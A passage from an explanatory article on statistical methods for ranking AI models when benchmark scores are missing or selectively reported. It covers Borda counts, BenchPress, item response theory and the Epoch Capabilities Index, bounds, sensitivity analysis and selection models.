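and every untested model gets $(N+1)/2$, exactly the middle. With ten models and four results, the tested models get places of 2.2, 4.4, 6.6 and 8.8, and the other six get 5.5 each. The method is therefore a relative of median imputation and has the same weakness. A model that comes third out of four gets a worse place than one that nobody tested.

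An example from Himmi and colleagues shows both the benefit and the cost. They took results for ten systems on XTREME, a test of language skills across many languages, and removed 18 of the 40 scores. These are four of the systems:

| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Place by average | Place by Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 3rd | 1st |
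| M4 | 88.3 | – | – | – | 2nd | 7th |
| M5 | – | – | – | – | last | 6th |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 1st | 5th |

Averaging the available scores ranks M7 first based on a single result, even though M0 scored higher on that task. The Borda count corrects this, but it also ranks M5, which has no results, above M4 and three other systems that have some.

To test the method, Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from four collections of results and compared the rankings before and after. When between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing, the Borda count's rankings stayed more than 10 points closer to the originals than averaging's did, on a scale where 100 means an identical order. However, they compared each method's ranking with the one the same method produced from the fuller data, so the test measures whether a ranking is stable, not whether it is accurate. Listing the systems alphabetically,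 for example, would get a perfect result. The choice of method matters because the two put the same system first in only 10% of trials on one collection and 52% on another.

Ranks also discard the size of each win. In the A and B example, the Borda count puts A ahead, but it would treat a 2-point lead and a 40-point lead the same if no other model scored in between.

### BenchPress

BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, predicts every missing score in a table. It extends the two-way fit by allowing for models that are good at different things. It has four steps:

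1. Convert each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, known as the logit. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90 to 95 counts nearly four times as much as going from 50 to 55.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A model's result is now its distance above or below the average model.
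3. Predict each missing result from the model's average standing, the benchmark's average, and a correction for how well that model suits that benchmark.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the prediction back into an ordinary score.

Because the second step sets every benchmark's average to zero, the prediction in the third step reduces to

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

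Here $\bar{x}_m$ is model $m$'s average standing on the benchmarks it has taken. The method also fits two numbers for each model ($u$) and two for each benchmark ($v$), and their products make up the correction. It repeatedly alternates between improving the models' numbers with the benchmarks' numbers fixed and doing the reverse. It keeps the numbers small unless the data clearly support larger ones, and it averages the results from ten random starting points.

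Model B shows why standardising helps. Suppose scores on the four benchmarks average 85, 75, 55 and 45, each with a standard deviation of 10. B's two published scores are then both 0.3 standard deviations above average. Ignoring the logit and the correction, the method would estimate that B is also 0.3 standard deviations above average on the other two, at 58 and 48. The easy benchmarks no longer inflate B's total, because B gets credit only for outscoring other models on them.

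Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors because their predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two. This was also true on the logit scale when they removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted each one's remaining scores from the older models and some of its own scores. The first factor is general ability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second, which has no equivalent in a two-way fit, separates subjects, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

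### How accurate the predictions are

For the main test, the two researchers hid a random half of each model's known scores, fitted BenchPress to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. They repeated this with different random choices and tried 84 combinations of method and scale. BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 points, just behind the best result of 4.62. Filling gaps with the benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10 points, and using the model's average standing gave about 8. On an updated table from August 2026, BenchPress's error was 4.43.

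GPT-5.5 also predicted the hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 when the names of the models and benchmarks were removed. Including the names lowered the error to 3.50, possibly because its training data included some of the scores.

A median error of 4.63 means that half the predictions miss by more than that, and some miss by far more. A range that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide on average. If BenchPress predicted 58 for Model B on benchmark 3, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 44.5 to 71.5. Each benchmark makes up a quarter of the total, so an error of 13.5 points on one moves B's total by about 3.4 points, which is more than A's lead.

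Filled-in scores rank two models more reliably when the true gap between them is larger. The researchers used BenchPress to fill in the hidden scores on each benchmark, then checked pairs of models in which at least one score had been hidden. BenchPress put 83.8% of these pairs in the right order, and 92.1% of those with a true gap of at least five points. It did less well at the top of the table, where most readers look. The predicted top tenth of models on a typical benchmark contained only 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

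Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. Predictions are better when:

- the benchmark has results from many models, the scores don't vary much, and another benchmark closely tracks it
- the model has many results of its own, scores highly, is a reasoning model, and resembles another model in the table
- the table includes models released recently relative to the one in question

Sharing a developer or a subject category made no clear difference once the researchers looked at the scores themselves. They also trained a program to estimate each prediction's likely error from these signals and from how much different methods disagreed. Among the 20% of predictions it rated safest, the median error was 1.83 points. A leaderboard could therefore fill in only the safest predictions and leave the other gaps blank.

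Two other figures from the paper look better than they should. BenchPress predicted scores for 27 models using only models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. But these medians include the scores BenchPress was given, counted as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, nearly half of its errors were automatically zero, and its reported error was 0.5. The same practice lowers the 3.93-point error in the headline claim that five well-chosen benchmarks can predict the rest of a model's results. The main figure of 4.63 doesn't have this problem, because it covers only hidden scores.

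### Published scores are not a sample of withheld ones

All of these accuracy figures come from hiding published scores. They measure how well BenchPress predicts published results, which may be quite different from those that developers withhold.

Suppose a large group of models have the same results on several benchmarks, and on another benchmark equal numbers of them would score 64, 58, 52 and 46. The developers whose models score 46 don't publish the result. The remaining scores average 58, so a method that learns from the published table will predict 58 for every model in the group. If a researcher tests the method by hiding published scores at random, its predictions will be 6 points too low, right, or 6 points too high, and the errors will average to zero. For the withheld scores, the predictions will always be 12 points too high, and repeating the test can't reveal this because it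 uses only published scores.

The same objection applies to the rules in the A and B example. If B's developer withheld the last two scores because they were 40 and 30, B's true mean is 59. The published table would be identical, so the two-way fit would still give B a mean of 68, and filling in medians would still give it 66.5.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their table aren't random, and their data depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. They say in one place that about half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. When several sources give a score for the same model and benchmark, they choose the developer's release post over an independent leaderboard.

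A better test would be to predict the missing scores, wait for some of them to appear, and then compare them with the predictions. None of the main studies of these methods seems to have done this. The test on 27 newer models comes closest, but it divides the data by when each model came out, not by when each score did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have released tables from May and August 2026, so anyone could fit BenchPress to the May table and check its predictions against scores for the same models that had appeared by August. The most useful scores would come from independent testers who ran a benchmark that the developer had left out. Scores that developers published late would be less useful, because those developers had still chosen to publish them.

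In one simulation, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* removed every wrong answer on certain items and kept the right ones, which is an extreme form of hiding failures. Its method still recovered the models' abilities and their order well. But the simulated benchmark had 1,000 items, so each model could have hundreds of other answers to make up for the missing ones. A model with only four published benchmark scores has much less data to make up for the scores it is missing.

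*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used real scores to test whether developers tune their models to certain benchmarks or publish results selectively. It estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a result at least once and once from the rest. Either practice should have made the models look better on the first group. The differences were not much larger than those from dividing the benchmarks at random, and the study found no statistically significant evidence of either practice. This is mildly reassuring about whole benchmarks, but the comparison could easily miss a single developer withholding a bad score on a popular benchmark. If most other developers publish their results on that benchmark, it still counts as part of the first group.

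### Minimum coverage

A leaderboard can also leave models with too many missing scores unranked. This limits guesswork, but the minimum number of reported scores has to be high to prevent errors like the one with Model B. Suppose the leaderboard requires three results out of four, and B's developer adds the 58 but still withholds the 48. The renormalised average gives B 74.7, still ahead of A's 70. The even blend gives B about 71, also ahead of A. Using medians gives B 67.25, which correctly ranks it below A and is close to its true average of 68.

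Requiring a minimum number of scores also makes prediction methods look more accurate. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of 181 models and 304 benchmarks, with near-duplicates merged, BenchPress had a median error of 4.92 points. The error fell to 4.63 when each model needed at least 15 results and each benchmark at least 8 models, and to 3.83 when the benchmark minimum rose to 16 models. But each test used only the remaining scores, so the lower error partly reflects the removal of hard-to-predict cases and doesn't apply to the excluded models.

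The first of those minimums removed 97 of the 181 models, 171 of the 304 benchmarks and 38% of the scores. Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek) have 63 of the 84 remaining models, while Mistral, Cohere and ByteDance have one each. Requiring a minimum number of results favours models that many people have tested, and requiring a minimum number of models per benchmark is more likely to exclude new benchmarks, which start with few results.

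Which benchmarks a leaderboard requires can matter more than how many. If B's developer must report benchmarks 3 and 4 but may leave out one of the others, its best option under a renormalised average is to drop benchmark 2. B then scores 64.7 and stays behind A. Requiring the hard benchmarks therefore keeps A ahead of B without any imputation. But hard benchmarks are often expensive to run, so the rule would also exclude models from developers who couldn't afford them, unless the leaderboard paid for the tests.

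## Linking models through shared benchmarks with item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty, a problem similar to comparing AI models evaluated on different benchmarks.

### The curve for one item

The two-parameter version of IRT describes each item by its difficulty $b$ and its slope $a$. A test taker with ability $\theta$ answers the item correctly with probability

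$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% for a model one unit above the item's difficulty and 27% for a model one unit below. With a slope of 2, those figures become 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two models more sharply. Models far above the difficulty nearly all succeed and models far below nearly all fail, so the item is of little use for ranking models within either group.

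Solving for ability gives

$$\theta = b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The logarithm is the logit, the same stretched scale that BenchPress uses. The curve also works for a whole benchmark if the expected score replaces the chance of success. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark where the average model scores 50%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope, where the average model scores 95%, the curve predicts that the model will score 96.6%, while a two-way fit would predict 105%.

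### Estimating ability from the answers that exist

To estimate an ability, the analyst looks for the value that makes the recorded answers most probable. If $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of all the recorded answers together, called the likelihood, is

$$L = \prod_{\text{recorded}} P^{\,x}\,(1-P)^{1-x}$$

A missing answer adds no factor to this product, so nobody has to fill it in. Suppose four items have a slope of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2. A model gets the first two right and the third wrong, and has no result for the fourth. The likelihood is 0.27 at an ability of 0, 0.32 at 1 and 0.23 at 2, and it peaks at an ability of about 0.8. Counting the missing answer as wrong would move the peak down to 0.5.

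In practice the difficulties and slopes are unknown too, so the analyst estimates them together with the abilities, which is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model R scores 73% on X and 27% on Y, which puts it about 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model S took only X and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above X's difficulty. Model T took only Y and scored 50%, which puts it at Y's difficulty, 20 points above X's. T therefore ranks above S, even though it scored lower and the two models took different benchmarks.

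Without R, this comparison would be impossible, because raising Y's difficulty and T's ability by the same amount would leave every predicted score unchanged. Relying on a single shared model is still risky. If a lucky run had given R 32% on Y, Y would look only 17.5 points harder than X, and every model that had taken only Y would lose 2.5 points. With dozens of shared models, one lucky run matters much less.

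Even a well-connected table doesn't determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. The analyst therefore has to choose an origin and a unit. The choice doesn't affect the ranking, but numbers from two separate fits aren't comparable unless both use the same origin and unit.

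### The first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The table held 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. When they relaxed that requirement, most estimates hardly moved, but more models came out much higher or lower than expected.

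The curve is fitted to whole-benchmark scores because item-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers are the same.

The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81. The index now fixes those two models at 150 and 130, so one of the old units is worth about 24 of today's points. The paper's estimate for OpenAI's o3 converts to 146.7, and Epoch AI's figure in September 2026 was 147.1.

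The fitted curves predicted scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The researchers also refitted the index on random selections of the benchmarks, and the estimated yearly progress of the best models stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of the old units in 95% of the fits. But random removal is a mild test, because developers don't choose at random which results to leave out.

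Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. If almost every model scores near zero, the scores fall on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. The researchers thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### Converting a score by hand

The current index uses the same curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

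| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index value of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A score of 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, converts to

$$145.4 + \frac{1}{0.08}\ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} = 145.4 + 4.5 \approx 150$$

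The same 59% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, would imply only about 147, because scores there climb faster as ability rises.

Small differences in benchmark scores affect the index far more near the ends of the scale. On WeirdML, going from 59% to 60% adds about half a point to the index, while going from 98% to 99% adds nearly nine. One or two faulty answer keys could easily produce the second difference. Epoch AI therefore scores a model only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90% after normalization. If it does, Epoch AI also keeps the model's other scores, including those close to 0% or 100%.

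### Uncertainty in the current index

The original method found a single best value for each ability, difficulty and slope. The current version is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each. Epoch AI publishes the average of a model's range and an interval that excludes the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power.

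Actual scores scatter around the curve, and the index describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation on benchmark $b$ when the expected score is 50%, the standard deviation elsewhere is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

For a benchmark with a $\sigma_b$ of 10 percentage points, the scatter is 6 points when the expected score is 90% and 2 points when it is 99%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_b$, so noisy benchmarks influence the result less.

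Dividing the scatter by the steepness of the curve shows roughly how precisely one score determines ability:

$$\text{error in ability} \approx \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. With a $\sigma_b$ of 10 percentage points, a score of 59% on WeirdML determines a model's ability to within about 5 index points either way, and a score of 72% on ARC-AGI to within about 2. A model's position can therefore be very uncertain when it has only a few results.

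Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, which seem to come from the method that the Bayesian version replaced, show how much the uncertainty varies between models. GPT-5.1 had a 90% interval from 148.5 to 150.8, while Qwen3-Max had a central value of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The two fixed models have no interval because the scale sets them at exactly 130 and 150, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to theirs.

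A model's index value can also change even when the model has no new results. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new scores for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which affects the index value of every model scored on that benchmark.

### How IRT compares with simple averages

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, compared IRT with simple averages on simulated data, where the true order of the systems is known. In three of the four simulated settings, some systems took only some of the tests. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

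| Simulated setting | Coverage | Gap between easiest and hardest item | Simple average | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 100% | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In the cybersecurity setting, a weak product faced only the three easiest kinds of attack, and the strongest faced only the four hardest kinds. Ranking by averages moved the third-best product up to first place and the second-best down to fifth. Item response theory ranked all eight products in the right order.

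Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5. In the worst case, the rank correlation for simple averages fell to 0.24, while for IRT it never went below 0.993. When results were missing completely at random, the correlation for averages never went below 0.77, so most of the drop came from some systems getting easier tests than others.

These results are strong evidence against simple averages and weaker evidence that IRT would do as well on a real leaderboard. Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter curve that the method then fitted, so the method was guaranteed to use the right type of curve. Each recorded cell in the main simulations summarized at least 200 trials, which left little noise. Public benchmark scores come from different testing set-ups, and a model may be better at some subjects than its overall ability suggests.

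More importantly for selective reporting, the missing results in Kang's simulations depended on the difficulty of the items. A weak product might have no results on the hard tests, but its results on the tests it did take reflected its ability, because none were removed after being seen. Kang acknowledges that data "missing not at random" could still bias IRT.

### When the gaps can be ignored

An analyst can safely leave missing scores out of the likelihood if the pattern of gaps adds no information about ability beyond the recorded scores. The probability of the observed data is the product of two factors, one for the recorded scores and one for the pattern of gaps given those scores. If the second factor doesn't depend on ability, dropping it doesn't change the ability estimate that maximizes the likelihood.

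A computerized exam can meet this condition even though its gaps are far from random. The computer picks each new question based on the student's earlier answers, so strong students get hard questions and never see the easy ones. But the recorded answers fully explain which questions are missing. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* examines whether an analyst can ignore the gaps in this kind of exam, and also when gaps come from time limits, skipped questions or letting students choose their tasks.

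Of these, students choosing which questions to answer is closest to a developer choosing which benchmarks to report. *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* (Bradlow and Thomas, 1998) gives conditions under which the standard methods remain valid. Except in extraordinary circumstances, after accounting for the answers a student gave, their choice must not depend on their ability or on how they would have done on the questions they skipped. Students who pick the questions they expect to do best on probably violate this condition. A developer can violate it more thoroughly by running all the benchmarks before choosing.

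Missing scores do less harm when their absence depends only on a model's ability than when it depends on the score itself. Suppose an evaluator runs a difficult benchmark only on models that early users have praised. That selection carries information about the models' ability that the likelihood leaves out, but the scores are still typical of models with that ability. If the evaluator instead deletes the low scores, the remaining ones are too high for the models' ability, and the curve converts them into ability estimates that are also too high.

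### A model that gains three points by omission

Suppose a model takes four benchmarks with the same difficulty, the same scatter and a slope of 0.1. It scores 40%, 45%, 55% and 60%. These scores are symmetric around 50%, so the model's estimated ability equals the benchmarks' difficulty.

| Scores published | Average score | Ability relative to the benchmarks' difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 55 and 60 | 50% | 0 |
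| 45, 55 and 60 | 53.3% | +1.3 |
| 55 and 60 | 57.5% | +3.0 |

If the developer publishes only the top two results, the estimate rises by about 3 points. IRT can't correct this by adjusting for difficulty, because the benchmarks are equally hard. The index would exclude a model with only two results, but if there were eight benchmarks, with two results at each of the same four scores, the developer could publish the best four and gain the same 3 points.

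Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 3-point gain equals about eleven weeks of progress at the frontier. It is also larger than many gaps between leading models. On September 1, 2026, the top four models in Epoch AI's data were within 1.5 points of one another.

The published interval doesn't allow for this error. With a $\sigma_b$ of 10 percentage points, two results near 50% determine ability to within about 3 points, so the interval would probably still include the true value. As with a simple average, more results chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without reducing the error.

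Selective reporting can also hurt developers who publish everything. Suppose many models' abilities are well established from other benchmarks and all equal the difficulty of a new one. Equal numbers of these models score 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% on it, but only those scoring 55% and 60% have published results. The fit will then make the new benchmark look about 3 points easier than it is. If a newcomer reports all its results and its main one is 50% on that benchmark, its ability estimate will be about 3 points too low.

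Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their better scores, and that relying on those alone could bias the index. Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a small, statistically insignificant advantage of 0.12 units on benchmarks that developers report. Frontier models were gaining about 0.55 units a year at the time, so the advantage equals a little over a fifth of a year's progress, much like in the invented example.

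### One ability or several

The curve gives each model a single ability, so it treats a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark as two measurements of the same thing. Suppose a model performs like a typical model with an index value of 160 on mathematics and 150 on coding. With four equally informative results in each field, its index value is about 155. If its developer publishes only the mathematics results, the index value rises to 160, a gain equal to more than four months of frontier progress. This can happen even if every published result is exactly what the model would get on a second run.

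The mix of benchmarks affects the score even when a model has results in both fields. With six coding results and two mathematics results, the same model would score about 152.5. The index summarizes whatever benchmark results are available for each model, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from its results in that field alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well than that model elsewhere. A model must have results on at least two of a field's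 benchmarks to receive a score for that field. The method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, so it can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models have consistently done better on software benchmarks than their general scores suggest, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap was larger in earlier models and was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. If a Claude model had only software results, its estimated general score would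 therefore tend to be too high, whatever the reason the other results were missing.

One remedy is to give each model several abilities. With two, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ say how much each skill counts on the item and $d$ sets its difficulty. A coding item might have a large $a_1$ and an $a_2$ near zero. Results in one field then raise the model's ability mainly in that field.

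In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested several such structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. They fitted each structure to samples of items and checked its predictions on held-out answers. The second column below is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

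| Structure | Right answer rated higher | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated specific one for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, with correlations between them | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general ability plus correlated specific ones | 0.77 | 0.32 |

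A single ability predicts the held-back answers well, and adding a specific ability for each benchmark improves the predictions slightly. The more flexible structure in the last row matched the correlations in the original data most closely but predicted the held-back answers much less well, which suggests that it fitted some of the noise.

Hardy and colleagues also found that answers to some items remained related after controlling for ability, whereas IRT usually assumes they are then independent. If two items are near-copies, a model that gets one right will nearly always get the other right, and counting them as separate evidence makes the ability estimate look more certain than it is.

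The Open LLM Leaderboard is a much easier case than the public score tables because nearly every model on it has results for all six benchmarks. Estimating more abilities per model from a sparse table can leave too little data for each ability. A model with four published scores and four abilities to estimate has only one score per ability, so the estimates would depend heavily on assumptions about how the abilities are related.

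Even the best structure in the table can't estimate a specific skill when the developer reports no results for it. A model's general ability can be estimated from other benchmarks, but the part specific to a benchmark can only be estimated from results on that benchmark. If a model has strong coding results and no mathematics results, the method can predict its mathematics score from its general ability, but the interval around that prediction should be wide. A leaderboard with separate field scores can leave the mathematics column empty, so that the coding results don't stand in for both.

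## Allowing for results withheld because they are bad

Linking predicts a missing score from a model's published results, but a developer may have withheld the score because it was worse than those results would predict. An analyst can't tell from the published table how much worse it was, but can still work out which rankings hold whatever the missing scores are, and how much the other rankings depend on assumptions about them.

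### Worst-case bounds

In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) argues that every inference from sample data also needs assumptions. He starts with as few as possible and adds others one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes.

Model B from the earlier examples reports 88 and 78 and omits two of four equally weighted benchmarks. Each missing score must be between 0 and 100, so B's mean lies between

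$$\frac{88+78+0+0}{4} = 41.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{88+78+100+100}{4} = 91.5$$

Model A has published all four results and averages 70, so the table alone doesn't show whether B's average would be higher or lower. B's possible average spans 50 points because half of its results are missing. If a model had results on only four of the 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, its plain average over all 41 could fall anywhere in a range of about 90 points.

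Further assumptions narrow the range. Suppose the best published scores on the two missing benchmarks are 75 and 65, and linking predicts that B would score 58 and 48.

| Assumption about B's withheld scores | Range for B's mean | Order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 to 91.5 | Unknown |
| No better than the best published scores | 41.5 to 76.5 | Unknown |
| No better than predicted | 41.5 to 68 | A ahead |
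| No better than predicted, and at most 20 points worse | 58 to 68 | A ahead by 2 to 12 |

These ranges ignore random error in the reported scores. If that error gives each end of the range a standard error of 2 points, the usual 95% margin would extend the range by 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points, at each end. Imbens and Manski show in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a smaller margin is enough, because the true mean can't be close to both ends at once. For a range this wide, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points.

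### When a withheld score beats the prediction

Under the assumption that withheld scores are no better than predicted, A leads by only 2 points. If B's two withheld scores were each 4 points better than predicted, B would tie with A. BenchPress's median error on published scores was more than 4 points, so B could catch up if both predictions were too low by a typical amount. This is more likely if B is a specialist whose published results are all outside its strongest field.

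Developers may also judge a result against a rival's score rather than a prediction. If B scored 63 where linking predicted 58, its developer might still leave the result out of a chart in which a competitor has 75. If the developer withholds every result below the best published score, readers can infer only that B's missing scores are below 75 and 65. This gives the range in the table's second row, which doesn't determine the order.

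Some results are missing for reasons other than a poor score. Claude Fable 5's missing ARC Prize result, for example, might have been very good. It is safer to assume that a missing result is bad if the developer probably ran the benchmark, such as when it published a result for its previous model.

Selective reporting by other developers has the opposite effect, because it makes linking predict too high a score for B. The assumption is then more likely to hold, but the top of the range is higher than necessary.

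### Finding the shift that changes the order

A sensitivity analysis starts from the predicted scores and lowers them step by step until two models swap ranks. If B's withheld scores are each $d$ points worse than predicted, its mean is $68 - d/2$. Suppose Model H has complete results and averages 65. B leads by 3 points when $d$ is 0, and the two models tie when $d$ reaches 6.

If the other model also has gaps, its total falls as well. When the same shift applies to both, they swap places at

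$$d = \frac{\text{difference between their totals}}{\text{difference between their shares of filled-in weight}}$$

For example, Model J is missing one of its four results and has a total of 66 with the gap filled in. It ties with B at a shift of $(68-66)/(0.5-0.25) = 8$ points. For A and B the formula gives −4, because B's withheld scores would have to be 4 points better than predicted to tie with A.

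Whether a 6-point shift is plausible depends on how many gaps are withheld bad results. If half of the gaps are tests that nobody ran, and the other half are withheld scores 12 points below the prediction, the average shift is 6. B's lead over H is therefore fragile. A lead that survived a 30-point shift would be much more convincing. A leaderboard could publish the swap point for each pair of neighbouring models without choosing a shift. It could also let readers set a different shift for each developer, since some publish far more of their results than others.

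### Hidden versions of a model

The same approach works when a developer tests several versions of a model in private and submits only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta's testing of 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Outsiders rarely know the number of variants, so Yang and Chen calculate how many a developer could have tested without invalidating a published lead.

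They divide each lead by its standard error to get a score called $z$. For a single version, a $z$ above 1.645 counts as evidence that it is better than its rival, because luck alone would produce such a lead less than 5% of the time. If a developer tries $k$ versions that are no better than the rival, and their leads vary independently, the chance that the best one gets a lead this large is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

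where $p$ is the chance for one version. The top claim in an older edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a $z$ of 2.61, for which $p$ is about 0.45%. The chance of a false lead is 4.9% with 11 independent tries and 5.3% with 12, so the claim survives up to 11.

Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they give the developer fewer independent chances to get lucky. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries. Whether the top claim still holds after allowing for 27 hidden variants therefore depends on how similar they were.

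Similarity is also easy to mismeasure. In one family of models, the correlation between variants was 0.90 when all questions were pooled but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. That average gave equal weight to a benchmark of 1,319 questions and one of 14,042. The variants differed more on the smaller benchmark, which contributed 91% of the random error.

Allowing for hidden variants makes no difference to most leads on that leaderboard, because they were already too small to pass the ordinary test for a single version. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 failed that test, and the median $z$ was 0.17.

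### Modelling the decision to report

Instead of trying a range of shifts, an analyst can attempt to estimate the effect of selective reporting from the data. Let $y$ be a score, and let $r$ be 1 if the developer reports it and 0 if not. There are two ways to write their joint probability:

$$P(y,r) = P(y)\,P(r \mid y) = P(r)\,P(y \mid r)$$

A selection model uses the first form, describing all the scores and then how the chance of reporting depends on them. A pattern-mixture model uses the second, describing reported and unreported scores separately.

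The economist James Heckman published the best-known selection model in 1979. It has one equation for reporting and another for the score:

$$r = 1 \ \text{ if } \ c+u>0, \qquad y = m+e$$

Here $c$ measures how strongly known circumstances favour reporting, and $m$ is the score that known facts predict. The terms $u$ and $e$ stand for everything the analyst can't see. They follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and $\sigma$, and their correlation is $\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, developers tend to report scores that are better than predicted. The average reported score is then

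$$m + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the chance of reporting and $\phi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve at $c$. The fraction shrinks as reporting becomes more common. Suppose two groups of models both have a true average of 60 and $\rho\sigma$ is 6:

| Chance of reporting | $\phi(c)/\Phi(c)$ | Average reported score | Average unreported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64.8 | 55.2 |
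| 90% | 0.20 | 61.2 | 49.5 |

An analyst would see only the reporting rates and the reported averages. If the groups are equally good, the 3.6-point difference between those averages must come from selective reporting. The two fractions differ by about 0.60, so $\rho\sigma$ is 3.6/0.60, or 6. Subtracting the bias from either average then gives the true mean of 60.

But if the groups might differ in quality, the same 3.6 points could be a real difference in ability. The method therefore needs an instrument, something that affects whether a result is reported but not the performance itself. Besides page limits, *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests the release dates of benchmark datasets. Dates are a doubtful choice for language models, because an older benchmark is more likely to have leaked into the training data and raised the score. A leaderboard could create a better instrument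 by offering free test runs to developers chosen at random.

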